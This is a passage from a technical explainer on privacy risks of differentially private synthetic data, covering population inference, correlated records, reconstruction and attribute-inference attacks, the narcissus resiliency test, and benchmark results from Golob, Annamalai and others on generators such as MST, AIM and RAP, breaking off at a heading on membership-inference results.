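They also converted the guarantee for the 2020 US census, whose state-level data have ε = 10.6 with δ = 10^−10. By the standard conversion, the release could raise an attacker's chance of guessing an attribute by more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. An older and more careful method gives 73 points, and theirs gives 52 in the worst case over all baselines. An increase of 52 points is still large, so the guarantee at ε ≈ 10 is real but not strong. With their method, a publisher who aims for a fixed level of risk can add about 20% less noise. In one test with a language model that classified sentiment, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

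For yes-or-no attributes, the general formula is looser than necessary. An attacker who knows that a patient smokes and that 30% of the clinic's smokers have lung disease can guess "healthy" and be right 70% of the time. If ε is 1 for changing one person's diagnosis, the general formula caps the attacker's accuracy at 89%, but a direct calculation lowers the cap to 73%. The two possible tables differ only in her diagnosis, so the two limits on errors apply to "sick" and "healthy" just as they did to "in" and "out". Her own record can therefore add at most three percentage points to the accuracy the attacker gets from the pattern among smokers.

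### What the landlord learns from the pattern

The 30% figure usually comes from the release. Someone who knows only that a patient attends the clinic should put her chance of having lung disease at 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Someone who has seen the table and also knows that she smokes should put it at 60 in 200, or 30%.

Without her record, the table shows 59 cases among 199 smokers (29.6%) if she was a sick smoker, or 60 among 199 (30.2%) if she was a healthy one. The landlord's belief rises from 10% to about 30% with or without her record. It rises equally for a smoker who has never been to the clinic, as long as she resembles the people who have. For a non-smoker, it falls from 10% to 5%.

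Reducing ε barely changes this. At ε = 0.1, the noise in each of the four counts typically moves the smokers' rate by about five points, and the published rate is still far above 10%. If ε limited the whole change in the landlord's belief about a patient, that belief could not rise from 10% to more than 12%. So the guarantee does not limit that change. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the noise would hardly affect the rate.

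Most successful guesses from synthetic tables seem to reflect patterns in the population. Golob and colleagues found this for most of what the attacks recovered when they compared people in the real table with similar people outside it.

### Why no useful release can prevent it

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. That standard would forbid the landlord's inference. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful release can meet it.

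They introduce the proof with an example. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Neither this fact nor the average reveals much alone, but together they give her height, even if she is not in the database and is not Lithuanian.

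The general proof constructs such a hint for any useful release. For example, a nurse who has seen the clinic's data could tell the landlord that two statements are either both true or both false: that his tenant has lung disease, and that smokers at the clinic have it more than five times as often as other patients. If the landlord thinks the claim about smokers is as likely to be true as false, the hint doesn't change his belief about the tenant. Then the clinic publishes its noisy table, which shows rates of 30.5% for smokers and 4.9% for other patients, and he knows that she has lung disease. Dwork and Naor do the same with a longer secret. They encrypt it with a key made from facts that the release will reveal and that the attacker could not have guessed. The attacker receives the encrypted secret as a hint and gets the key from the release. Error-correcting codes make the method work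 when the published facts are only approximately right.

Dwork and Naor concede that an attacker with such a convenient hint is "arguably contrived". They conclude that nobody can prevent disclosure in general without making the release useless. Encryption avoids this problem because only the intended reader holds a key, whereas the researcher and the landlord read the same public table.

### Whether population inference is a privacy harm

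Since an absolute guarantee against disclosure was impossible, Dwork and Naor defended a relative one, under which a bad disclosure can still happen but the presence of a person's data will not cause it. Dwork later illustrated this guarantee with the example of Mary, a smoker.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* distinguishes the two kinds of inference by changing the input. If the tenant stopped smoking, the landlord's prediction about her would change even though her medical file had not. The prediction is about smokers and applies to her only while she is one, whereas a fact copied from her file would still apply if she quit.

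This is a good argument that the table contains no secret of hers, but a weaker one that she has lost nothing. People can't easily leave categories such as age or ancestry, and a landlord who acts on a 30% chance will do so wherever the estimate came from. Refusing consent, the usual way to object, would not have helped her either.

### Correlated records, families and households

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy" (2011) that no method can be both useful and private without assumptions about how the data were generated. If people's records are correlated, an attacker may learn more about one person than one would expect from ε.

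Suppose an infection spreads to everyone in a home or to no one, and a clinic publishes the number of cases at each address with Laplace noise at ε = 1. For a household of five, the true count is either zero or five. An attacker who guesses "infected" whenever the published number exceeds 2.5 is right 96% of the time, compared with the 73% ceiling for one person at ε = 1. This is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, which compares tables that differ in one record, because these two tables differ in five.

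The household as a whole still has a guarantee of 5ε, because removing each member in turn changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The allowance δ grows faster, and for five people at ε = 1 it is 86 times as large. The table gives the highest accuracy an attacker starting from even odds could achieve in telling whether the whole group is in the data.

| Records that change together | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
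|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 2 | 55% | 88% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% |

Records in the table can reveal information about a relative who is not in it. If a woman's husband and two children are patients and she is not, their three records can still indicate whether she caught the infection. Differential privacy limits the combined privacy loss from including those records to 3ε.

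One remedy is to protect whole households. For homes of up to five people, the clinic would need Laplace noise of scale 5 to keep ε = 1. The count of 60 sick smokers would then be off by more than 15 about one time in 20, which still leaves the link with smoking visible. The clinic must first know which records belong to the same household. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that shared addresses can identify members of the same family, but a publisher without addresses may not be able to group them. Kulynych and colleagues describe a harder case, text from the open internet, where nobody can collect every document that mentions a given person, so the guarantee has to cover single documents.

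Extending this protection to ever larger groups eventually makes the released data useless. Kifer and Machanavajjhala defined a "free-lunch privacy" that requires similar outputs from any two tables. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that this stricter rule limits what a release can reveal about each person, no matter how the data are distributed. But under it, a clinic where 30% of smokers have lung disease would have to publish almost the same thing as a clinic where 5% do. Dwork and Naor had accepted that a release would reveal facts about large groups, since a database that exists to describe those groups cannot hide them.

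Some critics have written that differential privacy assumes independent records. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) collects several such statements and replies that this is a shortcoming only under one notion of privacy, roughly that a release should not reduce anyone's uncertainty about a sensitive fact. The definition of differential privacy compares what the algorithm would do with and without a record, and its guarantee holds however the records are related. According to *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016), if people's data are independent, ε also measures how much an attacker can learn about one person from the result. If the data are correlated, the attacker may learn more. By design, differential privacy does not count this additional learning.

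The smoking table is a mild case of the same problem. An attacker who already knew that 30% of smokers are ill could learn about a particular smoker only from her own record. The landlord didn't know the rate, so he learned something about her record from those of the other 199 smokers. His inference differs from the one about the infected household mostly in how many records are linked. A clinic can hide five linked records with somewhat more noise, but hiding 200 would mean hiding the link between smoking and disease.

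### A formal test for genuine reconstruction

If an attacker produces a record that matches a real patient, the record may have come from the patient's data or from a good guess about typical patients. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that separates the two cases. It arrives at this definition by showing how simpler ones fail.

Their example is a collection of images in which, on average, half are the Mona Lisa and the rest are photographs of ordinary citizens. An attacker who "recovers" the Mona Lisa has achieved nothing. Comparing every attacker with the best fixed guess that someone could make without seeing the release would rule out this false alarm, but it would also miss real privacy breaches. The best fixed guess is the Mona Lisa, which succeeds on almost any large collection, so no attacker can do noticeably better. Under this comparison,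 even an attacker who extracts a citizen's private photograph would be judged harmless.

The limits of Kulynych and colleagues also use a fixed baseline, and the same weakness can appear with medical data. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, guessing "healthy" for everyone is right 99.99% of the time, so an attack that correctly identified every sick person would raise accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

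Cohen and colleagues considered ignoring any guess whose chance of success on fresh data is above a cut-off, but the right cut-off depends on the problem. If the data are random bits, every guess about one bit has a 50% chance of success, so with a cut-off below 50%, every algorithm would count as safe, including one that publishes the bits.

Their solution is to make each attacker its own baseline, and they call it **Narcissus resiliency**, after the youth in Greek myth who became obsessed with his own reflection. Draw two tables S and T independently from the same population. Run the generator on S only, and let the attacker see the output and make a guess. Then check the guess against both tables. The generator passes if, for every attacker,

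Pr[guess is valid for S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[guess is valid for T] + δ.

The attacker wants a guess that is right about S and wrong about T. The Mona Lisa does not count because it is right about both, but a citizen's photograph that is right about S would count, since it is very unlikely to be in T. If an attacker's guesses about lung disease at the clinic hold for 80% of patients in S and 78% in T, an ε of 0.03 is enough to account for the difference. Another attacker might write down a detailed record, with an exact age, a postcode and two rare diagnoses, that matches someone in S 40% of the time and someone in T 1% of the time. If δ is negligible, no ε below about 3.7 would account for that difference. The memorization gap uses the same comparison, with patients kept out of the real table serving as T.

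*Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) explains the advantage: nobody has to define in advance which facts are generic, because the attacker has to find one that isn't. With a suitable rule for what counts as a valid guess, the framework becomes the usual definition of security against membership inference. Differential privacy fits a variant in which S and T differ in a single record and a coin flip decides which one the generator uses. Cohen and colleagues prove that a differentially private algorithm passes this variant for every rule about valid guesses, with the same ε and δ. They also prove that an algorithm that isn't differentially private fails for at least one rule, although this proof loses a factor of two in δ. For algorithms known to be differentially private, *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) derives substantially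 tighter limits that still measure each attacker against its own baseline.

Passing the test for one kind of guess is a much weaker guarantee than differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm that publishes the exact share of people with some trait, unless the share is close to 0% or 100%. It passes against an attacker who tries to guess one person's trait, provided that the records are independent draws from the population. But two releases that could each pass alone would fail together if one gave the exact share for everyone and the other gave it for everyone except the newest patient. Subtraction would then reveal that patient's trait, as it did with the two salary averages.

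The test also evaluates how an algorithm behaves over many possible tables, so it can't determine whether one published table exposes one person. For that, Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at the length of the attacker's program. A record counts as extracted if a short program can produce it from the release and no comparably short program can produce it without the release. A record with many unusual details would take a long program to produce without the release, so a short program that recovers it must be using the release. A typical record is easier to produce without the release, so recovering it is weaker evidence of extraction. But no general method can compute the length of the shortest program. An auditor can only check that none of several compression programs shrinks the record to the size of the attack program. If they all miss a pattern in the record, an ordinary guess would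 look like an extraction.

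## Experiments on linking records and guessing hidden attributes

Attacks often achieve much less than the mathematical limits allow. Researchers measure the success of attacks by running them. They generate a synthetic table from a real one, hide some columns of the real records, and count how many hidden values they can guess from the synthetic rows.

### Predicting a hidden column

In the standard attribute-inference attack, the landlord trains a model on the synthetic table to predict a hidden attribute from quasi-identifiers. He then gives it the tenant's quasi-identifiers, which he might find on a social media profile. He trains another model on the same rows to guess a second hidden attribute, such as diabetes. He doesn't need to know which generator produced the table. Each model is typically a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort people by a series of questions,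 such as whether they are over 60. The forest predicts the most common answer among its trees.

Stadler and colleagues applied this attack to synthetic tables, but the correct guesses in their test may all have been population inference. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) point out in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* that the attacker could guess a target's hidden value precisely even when the target's record was not in the real table. Later researchers have dealt with this problem either by repeating the attack on people outside the real table or by replacing the target's true value with a random one that no pattern in the population can predict.

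### Anonymeter and its control group

Anonymeter, a toolkit that Giomi and colleagues published in 2023, uses people outside the table as a comparison group. *Learning Tunable and Auditable Specifications for Private Tabular Data* (Plein and Turcotte, 2026) describes its three attacks. One guesses a secret attribute by copying it from the nearest synthetic row. Another looks for a description that fits exactly one person in the real table. The third, the linkability attack, tests whether two partial records belong to the same person.

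Anonymeter imitates two separate files by splitting the columns of a real record into two sets, such as age, sex and postcode in one and smoking and diagnoses in the other. It then finds the k synthetic rows closest to the record on each set of columns. If any row is among the closest on both sets, it treats the two halves as a match.

Some links will be correct only because the synthetic table reproduces typical combinations of attributes. Anonymeter therefore repeats the attack on a control group of records that were not used to train the generator. Its score measures memorization by counting only how much more often the attack succeeds on the training records.

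Plein and Turcotte used seven datasets to test the attacks on their own generator, which writes readable rules and has no formal privacy guarantee. With one neighbour on each side, the linkability risk never exceeded 0.01. The highest score was 0.06, with ten neighbours, on a heart-disease table of only 303 patients. These low scores are weak evidence about private generators, because Plein and Turcotte did not attack MST or AIM. They mention that Giomi and colleagues found some risk from DP-CTGAN under all three attacks.

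### Outliers and the cost of protecting them

In Stadler and colleagues' best-known experiment, the attacker tried to tell whether a person's record was in the real table. The researchers measured each person's "privacy gain", which is 1 if the attacker did no better than chance and 0 if publishing the synthetic table exposed the person as much as publishing the real one would have. They tested five randomly chosen people and five hand-picked outliers with rare or extreme values from each of two datasets. The real and synthetic tables had 1,000 rows each.

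The randomly chosen people had gains close to 1, even though none of the three generators in this test was differentially private. The outliers had much lower gains. In the Texas dataset, four of the five had gains below 0.8 with every generator under one version of the attack, and one had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, which an average over everyone in the table would have hidden.

Stadler and colleagues then tested PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1. After they corrected errors in the software, most outliers received the guaranteed protection. They concluded that this protection made the data significantly less useful, and that a publisher could not predict which patterns would survive. They also compared PrivBayes with an older clean-up procedure from NHS England, which groups values and deletes rare rows. The NHS procedure protected the people whose rows it deleted almost perfectly but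 left some others with privacy gains of 0.1 or less. PrivBayes spread the protection more evenly, although one outlier's gain fell from 1.0 to 0.81.

The conclusion about lost usefulness is now out of date for large tables. It came from two older generators at a very strict ε on 1,000 records. With 10,000 records from the Adult census data, Golob and colleagues found that a classifier trained on AIM's table at ε = 1 predicted income 98% as well as one trained on real data. A classifier trained on MST's table at ε = 0.1 did only 65% as well. Small tables remain a problem. On a dataset of 398 cars, models that Plein and Turcotte trained on MST or AIM tables at ε = 1 predicted nothing, because the cells the generators measured held one record on average.

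### A linear-programming attack on ordinary people

Stadler's results suggested that outliers bear most of the risk. Annamalai and colleagues set out to show that generators can also expose ordinary people, and that this exposure goes beyond population inference. They sample 1,000 real records and pick a random target whose combination of known attributes is unique. They replace the target's secret attribute, which has two possible values, with the result of a coin flip, and then run the generator. The attacker tries to guess the result from the synthetic table. Since population patterns can't help predict a coin flip, any accuracy above 50% must come from the target's own record.

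The attacker also knows every attribute except the secret one for all 1,000 people. That is a lot, but it can happen when an agency publishes several versions of the same data. The US Census Bureau, for example, has released one of its income surveys both as records and as a synthetic table. The attack has five steps:

1. List every question that combines the secret with two known attributes, such as what share of women in their sixties have the disease. The datasets in the experiment allowed about 5,000 such questions.
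2. Read each share from the synthetic table.
3. Multiply each share by the number of real people in that group, which the attacker can count. The result estimates how many people in the group have the disease.
4. Give every person an unknown number between 0 and 1, and use a linear program, a standard optimization method, to choose all the numbers at once so that the group totals come as close as possible to the estimates.
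5. Round the target's number to 0 or 1.

Suppose a clinic has only three patients in their sixties. Ana smokes and lives in postcode 4420, Ben smokes and lives in 4410, and Clara doesn't smoke and lives in 4410. In the synthetic table, lung disease affects 52% of smokers in their sixties, 49% of women in their sixties, and 3% of people in their sixties from 4410. Each group contains two of the real patients, so doubling the percentages gives estimated case counts of 1.04 for Ana and Ben, 0.98 for Ana and Clara, and 0.06 for Ben and Clara. The only values that fit all three totals are 0.98 for Ana, 0.06 for Ben and 0 for Clara, which reveals that Ana has the disease even though each percentage describes two people.

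The attack works only if the synthetic table reproduces small groups accurately. If noise had moved each estimate by a whole person, the three totals would not have pointed to Ana. The attack also needs many questions. It failed when limited to the roughly 100 questions that combined the secret with only one known attribute.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on a California extract of a US census survey, with sex as the secret, and on records of San Francisco fire calls. RAP, which adjusts synthetic rows until all their three-way marginals match the real ones, was the most exposed generator. Without differential privacy and with a million synthetic rows, the attack guessed the coin flip correctly 87.4% of the time on the census data and 94.8% on the fire data, up to 9.6 percentage points better than earlier attacks. The attack did no better than chance against CTGAN, which also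 reproduced the marginals poorly.

The attack was much less accurate with fewer synthetic rows. Accuracy fell to about 72% on the census data and 73% on the fire data when the publisher released 1,000 rows from RAP instead of a million, and to about 55% on both with 100 rows. A small sample gives less precise estimates of the shares used in the attack. A publisher who tests a short table and then releases a long one from the same generator will underestimate the risk, unless the generator has a guarantee that covers any number of rows.

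A differentially private version of RAP with a moderate budget of ε = 10 cut the attack's accuracy on the census data by 38.4 points, to about 49%, which is no better than random guessing. The attack's accuracy rose again at larger budgets. The table below shows the loss in usefulness as the average error on random sets of three columns, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

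| Generator | Data | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | Census | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| RAP | Fire calls | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| PrivBayes | Census | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PrivBayes | Fire calls | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Annamalai and colleagues treated an error below 0.20 as good enough for some research. Private RAP at ε = 10 nearly met that standard on the census data, but not on the fire data. The researchers found no setting for the generators without a privacy guarantee that kept both the error below 0.20 and the attack's accuracy below 60%. They used only 1,000 real records, so a publisher with a bigger table should expect smaller errors.

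### Fourteen attacks on thirteen generators

Golob and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far in June 2026. They ran fourteen attacks against thirteen ways of protecting data, on five datasets. Six of the thirteen were differentially private: MST, AIM, PrivBayes, PrivSyn, MWEM-PGM and Private-GSD. The others included neural networks without that guarantee and two older methods that edit real records, cell suppression and rank swapping. Cell suppression deletes the records of people whose quasi-identifiers are too rare and publishes the rest unchanged. Rank swapping exchanges numerical values, such as age or working hours, between similar records and leaves the other columns unchanged.

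Golob and colleagues' attacks had already come first in the 2025 round of NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle, in which some teams protect data and others attack it. In one part of the competition, attackers knew seven columns of 1940 census records from Arizona and had to guess the other 18, so a perfect score was 1,800. The team's top entry scored 1,078 against rank swapping and 415 against cell suppression. Against MST it scored 349 at ε = 1 and 338 at ε = 10, so the larger privacy budget didn't help the attacker.

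The score gives extra credit for rare values. Each correct guess earns the number of people in the table divided by the number who share the guessed value. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have lung disease, a correct guess of "sick" earns 10 points and a correct guess of "healthy" earns about 1.1. Guessing "healthy" for everyone would be right 90% of the time but earn only 1,000 of the 2,000 available points, a score of 50. An attacker who guesses "sick" for the 200 smokers and "healthy" for everyone else is right about 60 sick smokers and 760 healthy non-smokers, which is only 82% of patients but gives a score of 72. The score thus gives more weight to identifying sick people, which is what causes the harm.

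The baseline, guessing the most common value, always scores 100 divided by the number of possible values. Golob and colleagues report the average score over all hidden attributes. On Adult, the attacker knew six attributes (age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status) and had to guess nine. Several of the nine have many possible values, so the baseline averages only about 10. The next table gives the scores of a random forest on 10,000 records.

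| Published table | Random forest's score |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always guess the most common value | about 10 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 20.9 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 24.1 |
| MST, ε = 1000 | 25.4 |
| Rank swapping | 25.7 |
| Synthpop (no guarantee) | 28.8 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model (no guarantee) | 38.9 |
| Cell suppression | 52.3 |

The choice of generator affected scores far more than the choice of attack. Against any one table, the three best attacks scored within about three points of one another. The strongest on average was a new attack called CoBP-RA, which starts with a random forest's guesses and corrects them using relationships between the hidden columns. For example, if the forest is confident about someone's working hours but unsure about their occupation, CoBP-RA checks which occupations go with those hours among the synthetic rows most similar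 to that person. These corrections raised the average score only from 26.5 to 28.2. An attacker who knew which attack to trust for each person would have gained about 11 points, but couldn't learn this from the synthetic table.

Golob and colleagues ran the linear-programming attack on eight hidden columns with two possible values each, such as income, sex and stroke, and at least one other attack did better on every column. On sex in the larger Adult sample, the linear-programming attack scored 76.1 and a random forest scored 80.4. This is compatible with its success in the coin-flip game, where the coin flip had removed the population patterns that ordinary models rely on.

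### Why the scores level off above ε = 10

For all six private generators, the attacker's score rose steeply up to about ε = 10 and then changed little. Averaged over three attacks on Adult, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 added between 5.7 and 11.4 points, depending on the generator and on what the attacker knew. Raising it from 10 to 1000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points. Golob and colleagues conclude that the noise matters little by then, and that the limit is what each generator can represent. This is consistent with MST's accuracy, which improves little with a larger budget because its one tree of column pairs never grows.

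The rise below ε = 10 is less alarming when broken down by column. One of the hidden Adult columns is a numerical code for education, which the attacker already knew in words. Scores for this column against MST rose from 22.0 at ε = 0.1 to 79.6 at ε = 10, accounting for about three-quarters of the increase in the overall average. Most of the rest comes from a column for family relationship, which is closely tied to marital status and sex. For income, the most obviously sensitive column, the score was 59.5 at ε = 0.1 and 59.3 at ε = 1000, against a baseline of 50. An attacker could learn the same modest amount about income from these tables at every budget, as one would expect from population inference.

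Two generators' scores did not level off. Private-GSD's kept rising by two to three points above ε = 10, and so did AIM's, mostly under the naive Bayes attack, which adds up the separate clues from each known column. AIM measures larger marginals as its budget grows, so it can keep adding relationships. Golob and colleagues did not test other generators, including private neural networks and language models, so the levelling-off may not apply to them. It also does not extend to attacks that detect who was in the data, which keep improving against MST and Private-GSD up to ε = 1000.

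The results also depended on the data and the attacker's knowledge. On a health survey of 1,000 people with mostly yes-or-no answers, the random forest scored 42.5 against MST at ε = 1, the same as the baseline, but 75.1 against the diffusion model. At large privacy budgets, Private-GSD and AIM overtook MST as the most revealing private generators on that survey. MST's tree preserves a single strong link well, such as the one between the two education columns, but misses most of the health data's many weak links.

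Which attributes the attacker knew mattered more than how many. On the Adult dataset, averaged over all generators, going from three known attributes to six raised the random forest's score by 15.5 points, but four more added only 2.7. Six attributes about a person's work gave a higher score than six demographic ones (27.8 against 24.2). On the health survey, however, ten demographic attributes gave a higher score than ten behavioural ones. A publisher who tests a table against the wrong set of quasi-identifiers can easily misjudge the risk.

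### The memorization test

Golob and colleagues also measured the memorization gap, in a test motivated by narcissus resiliency. They gave the attacker every attribute except income for 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, and averaged the results of three attacks over five separate samples. The baseline is 50.

| Published table | People in the table | People outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
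| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| Private-GSD, ε = 1 | 56.5 | 54.4 | +2.1 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 57.0 | 56.6 | +0.4 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | +1.0 |

The gaps for the private generators ran from −0.1 to +2.1 points, and none differed reliably from zero. The diffusion model memorized about as much as rank swapping, which publishes real records with some values exchanged. Synthpop, which builds each column from the previous ones, had no privacy guarantee but still showed almost no gap. Synthpop exposed people outside the table as much as the diffusion model did, so a publisher who measured only that exposure would have judged the two equally safe.

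The privacy guarantee explains the small gap at ε = 1 but not at ε = 1000, where the formula rules out almost nothing. The more likely reason at ε = 1000 is that these generators measure broad counts for one, two or sometimes a few columns, after sorting numbers such as age into 20 bands. Such counts reveal little about any one person, even without much noise. A future generator that preserved finer detail could have a much larger gap at the same ε.

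For MST at ε = 1000, the uncertainty range for the average runs from −4.5 to +6.5 points, so the test could have missed a gap of several points. The average can also hide a few badly exposed people, as Golob and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a generator reveals the income of 10 people out of 1,000 with certainty, and the attacker would otherwise have guessed right for half of them. The average would rise by only half a point, which this experiment could not distinguish from zero.

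The size of the gap also depends on the attack and the data. On a table of California house prices, CoBP-RA had a much higher error than the random forest when attacking the diffusion model, but its gap was about three times as large (0.112 against 0.034). CoBP-RA relies on the synthetic rows nearest the target, where copied details show up. A smoother statistical method found almost no gap. On the same table, Synthpop, which had shown little sign of memorization on Adult, showed as much as the diffusion model. For MST, the gaps stayed close to zero at ε from 1 to 100, though CoBP-RA found one of 0.039 at ε = 1000.

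### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Annamalai and colleagues concluded that synthetic data can leak information about ordinary individuals, while Golob and colleagues attributed most successful guesses to population patterns. Both tests for individual leakage used real tables of 1,000 records, so table size does not explain the difference.

Most of the difference between the two papers' results comes from the generators. The accuracies of 87% and 95% were for RAP without differential privacy, which copies all three-way marginals exactly. Golob and colleagues did not test RAP. In both papers, one person's record reveals very little at ε = 10, where the attack on private RAP did no better than chance on the census data.

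The two measures also differ in how they treat population patterns. In the coin-flip game, half of the targets have a secret that contradicts what is typical of people like them, so guessing the typical value is right only half the time. The memorization test uses people's real values, many of which the attacker would have guessed without the record. As a rough conversion, 72% accuracy in the game is what an attacker would get by learning the secrets of 44% of targets and tossing a coin for the rest. If population patterns alone gave 75% accuracy, the same attacker would be right about 86% of people in the table and 75% of people outside it, a gap of 11 points. RAP's leakage in the memorization test would therefore be similar to the diffusion model's, even with only 1,000 published rows.

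The results still disagree at large privacy budgets. Annamalai and colleagues found that an attack on PrivBayes at ε = 100 lost up to 23.2 points of accuracy when the release had 100 rows instead of a million, so the attack on the million-row release must have done far better than chance. Golob and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.8 points for PrivBayes at ε = 1000, with an uncertainty range reaching 2.5. Both teams used the same software package. Extra knowledge about other people can't explain the difference, because the best attack on PrivBayes was the ordinary predictive model, which needs only the target's own details.

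Two differences in the set-up could explain it. Annamalai and colleagues let PrivBayes record larger combinations of columns (a network of degree 3 rather than 2), and in a table of 1,000 people many such combinations describe only one person. They also published a million rows, whereas the main benchmark of Golob and colleagues drew 10,000 rows from 10,000 records. Running both tests on the same tables would show whether the set-up is the cause. Until someone does, a small gap at a large ε has been shown only for particular settings, and a publisher who changes them should measure again.

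### Who is most exposed

Golob and colleagues also scored each person separately. Before running any attack, they labelled the 10% of people with the most unusual quasi-identifiers as outliers. The first column below gives the outliers' average score as a multiple of everyone else's. The other columns give average scores by race, which can be compared only within this table.

| Published table | Outliers compared with others | American Indian or Alaska Native | Black | White |
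|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 2.3 times | 4.1 | 61.0 | 29.8 |
| TabDDPM | 3.4 times | 8.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Synthpop | 1.0 times | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 1.0 times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MST, ε = 1000 | 1.3 times | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The diffusion model exposed American Indian and Alaska Native people, who make up 1.1% of the Adult data, about seven times as much as white people. Few synthetic rows share an unusual combination of attributes, so each of those rows is likely to trace back to a single real person. Most of the outliers' extra exposure came from their occupations and working hours. Cell suppression reduced the exposure of the smallest groups because it deletes many of their records, but it left larger groups exposed, Black people most of all.

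Under MST, every group's score stayed within 1.5 times the average, even at ε = 1000. The scores for the smallest groups are uncertain, since one has only about 70 members and its score changed from 0.19 to 0.16 when the team repeated the analysis. A stronger attack raised the average score but did not change which people were most exposed.

More data did not always improve privacy. When the health survey grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people, the random forest's score against the diffusion model fell from 75.1 to 47.7, because each person's record had less influence on the model. Its score against cell suppression rose from 58.6 to 87.1. In a larger table, more people share their quasi-identifiers with at least four others, so cell suppression publishes their records unchanged instead of deleting them.

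## Experiments on detecting who was in the data

Membership matters most when everyone in a table shares a sensitive trait, as with the insurer and the lung clinic. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same risk in *Synth-MIA* for a hospital that publishes a synthetic table of its cancer patients. The small memorization gaps of private generators don't rule out this risk, because a membership attack can add up small changes across many published counts, even though one record may change each count too little to improve a guess about income.

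Researchers test membership inference attacks by drawing a real table from a larger population, generating a synthetic table from it, and picking targets, usually half from inside the real table and half from outside. The attack ranks the targets by how likely they are to be members of the real table. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random outsider.

### Shadow modelling

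Suppose an attacker has records of 100,000 people from the clinic's region and knows that the clinic used MST at ε = 10. The attacker draws 1,000 of these people, adds the target, and runs MST to get a synthetic table, then does the same without the target. After several hundred runs, the attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of table apart and applies it to the table the clinic published. Stadler and colleagues used this method, called shadow modelling, in their experiment on outliers. Their classifier worked from summaries of each table, such as column averages and correlations. TAPAS, a toolkit that Houssiau and colleagues published in 2022, instead counts the synthetic rows that match the target on chosen sets of columns.

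Shadow modelling works on any generator that the attacker can run, but it takes a lot of computation. When Golob and colleagues used TAPAS to attack Private-GSD tables of 10,000 rows in 2024, making the 500 shadow tables took 387 days of processor time. They had already changed the software to use the same batch of shadow tables for every target.

### How MAMA-MIA works

Golob and colleagues designed MAMA-MIA to avoid most of this cost. It builds on their way of predicting a generator's marginals from 50 trial runs on auxiliary data, meaning the attacker's records of people from the same population. The attack has four steps:

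1. Count how many of the trial runs, all at the publisher's ε, selected each marginal. Each run can stop once it has made its selection, before the generator writes any rows.
2. For each marginal, find the share of synthetic rows that match the target's values, and the share of auxiliary records that match them.
3. Divide the synthetic share by the auxiliary share.
4. Multiply each ratio by the number of runs that selected that marginal, and add up the results.

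In symbols, the score of a target t is

score(t) = Σ w × P_synth(t) / P_aux(t),

where the sum runs over the marginals, w is the number of runs that selected the marginal, and the two P's are the shares in step 2. PrivBayes measures how one column depends on its parents, so for that generator the attack uses the share of rows with the target's value among the rows that match the target on the parent columns.

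Suppose the target is a smoker in his eighties. Smokers in their eighties make up 2 of every 1,000 people in the auxiliary data and 3 of the 1,000 rows in the clinic's synthetic table, so the ratio is 0.003 / 0.002 = 1.5. If MST linked age with smoking in 48 of the 50 runs, this pair adds 48 × 1.5 = 72 to his score, compared with 48 if the two shares had been equal.

The ratio is evidence because a real table of 1,000 people would contain about two such smokers without him and about three with him. The evidence is weak, since a random sample of 1,000 people would contain three or more about one time in three anyway. Common combinations are even weaker evidence. If 200 in every 1,000 people are non-smokers in their sixties, one more member of that group moves the ratio from 1 to about 1.004. The attack therefore adds up many weak clues, and it works best on people with several rare combinations.

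The noise hides these differences at small ε. For a table with 15 columns, MST measures 14 linked pairs. If it uses a third of its budget on these measurements and δ is 10^−9, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of roughly 40 at ε = 1, 5 at ε = 10 and 0.2 at ε = 1000. A difference of one person is therefore lost in the noise at ε = 1 but clear at ε = 1000. It is also harder to predict which marginals MST will select when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, most of the pairs it selected appeared in fewer than half of the trial runs, while at larger budgets most appeared in more than three-quarters.

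### Results on single people

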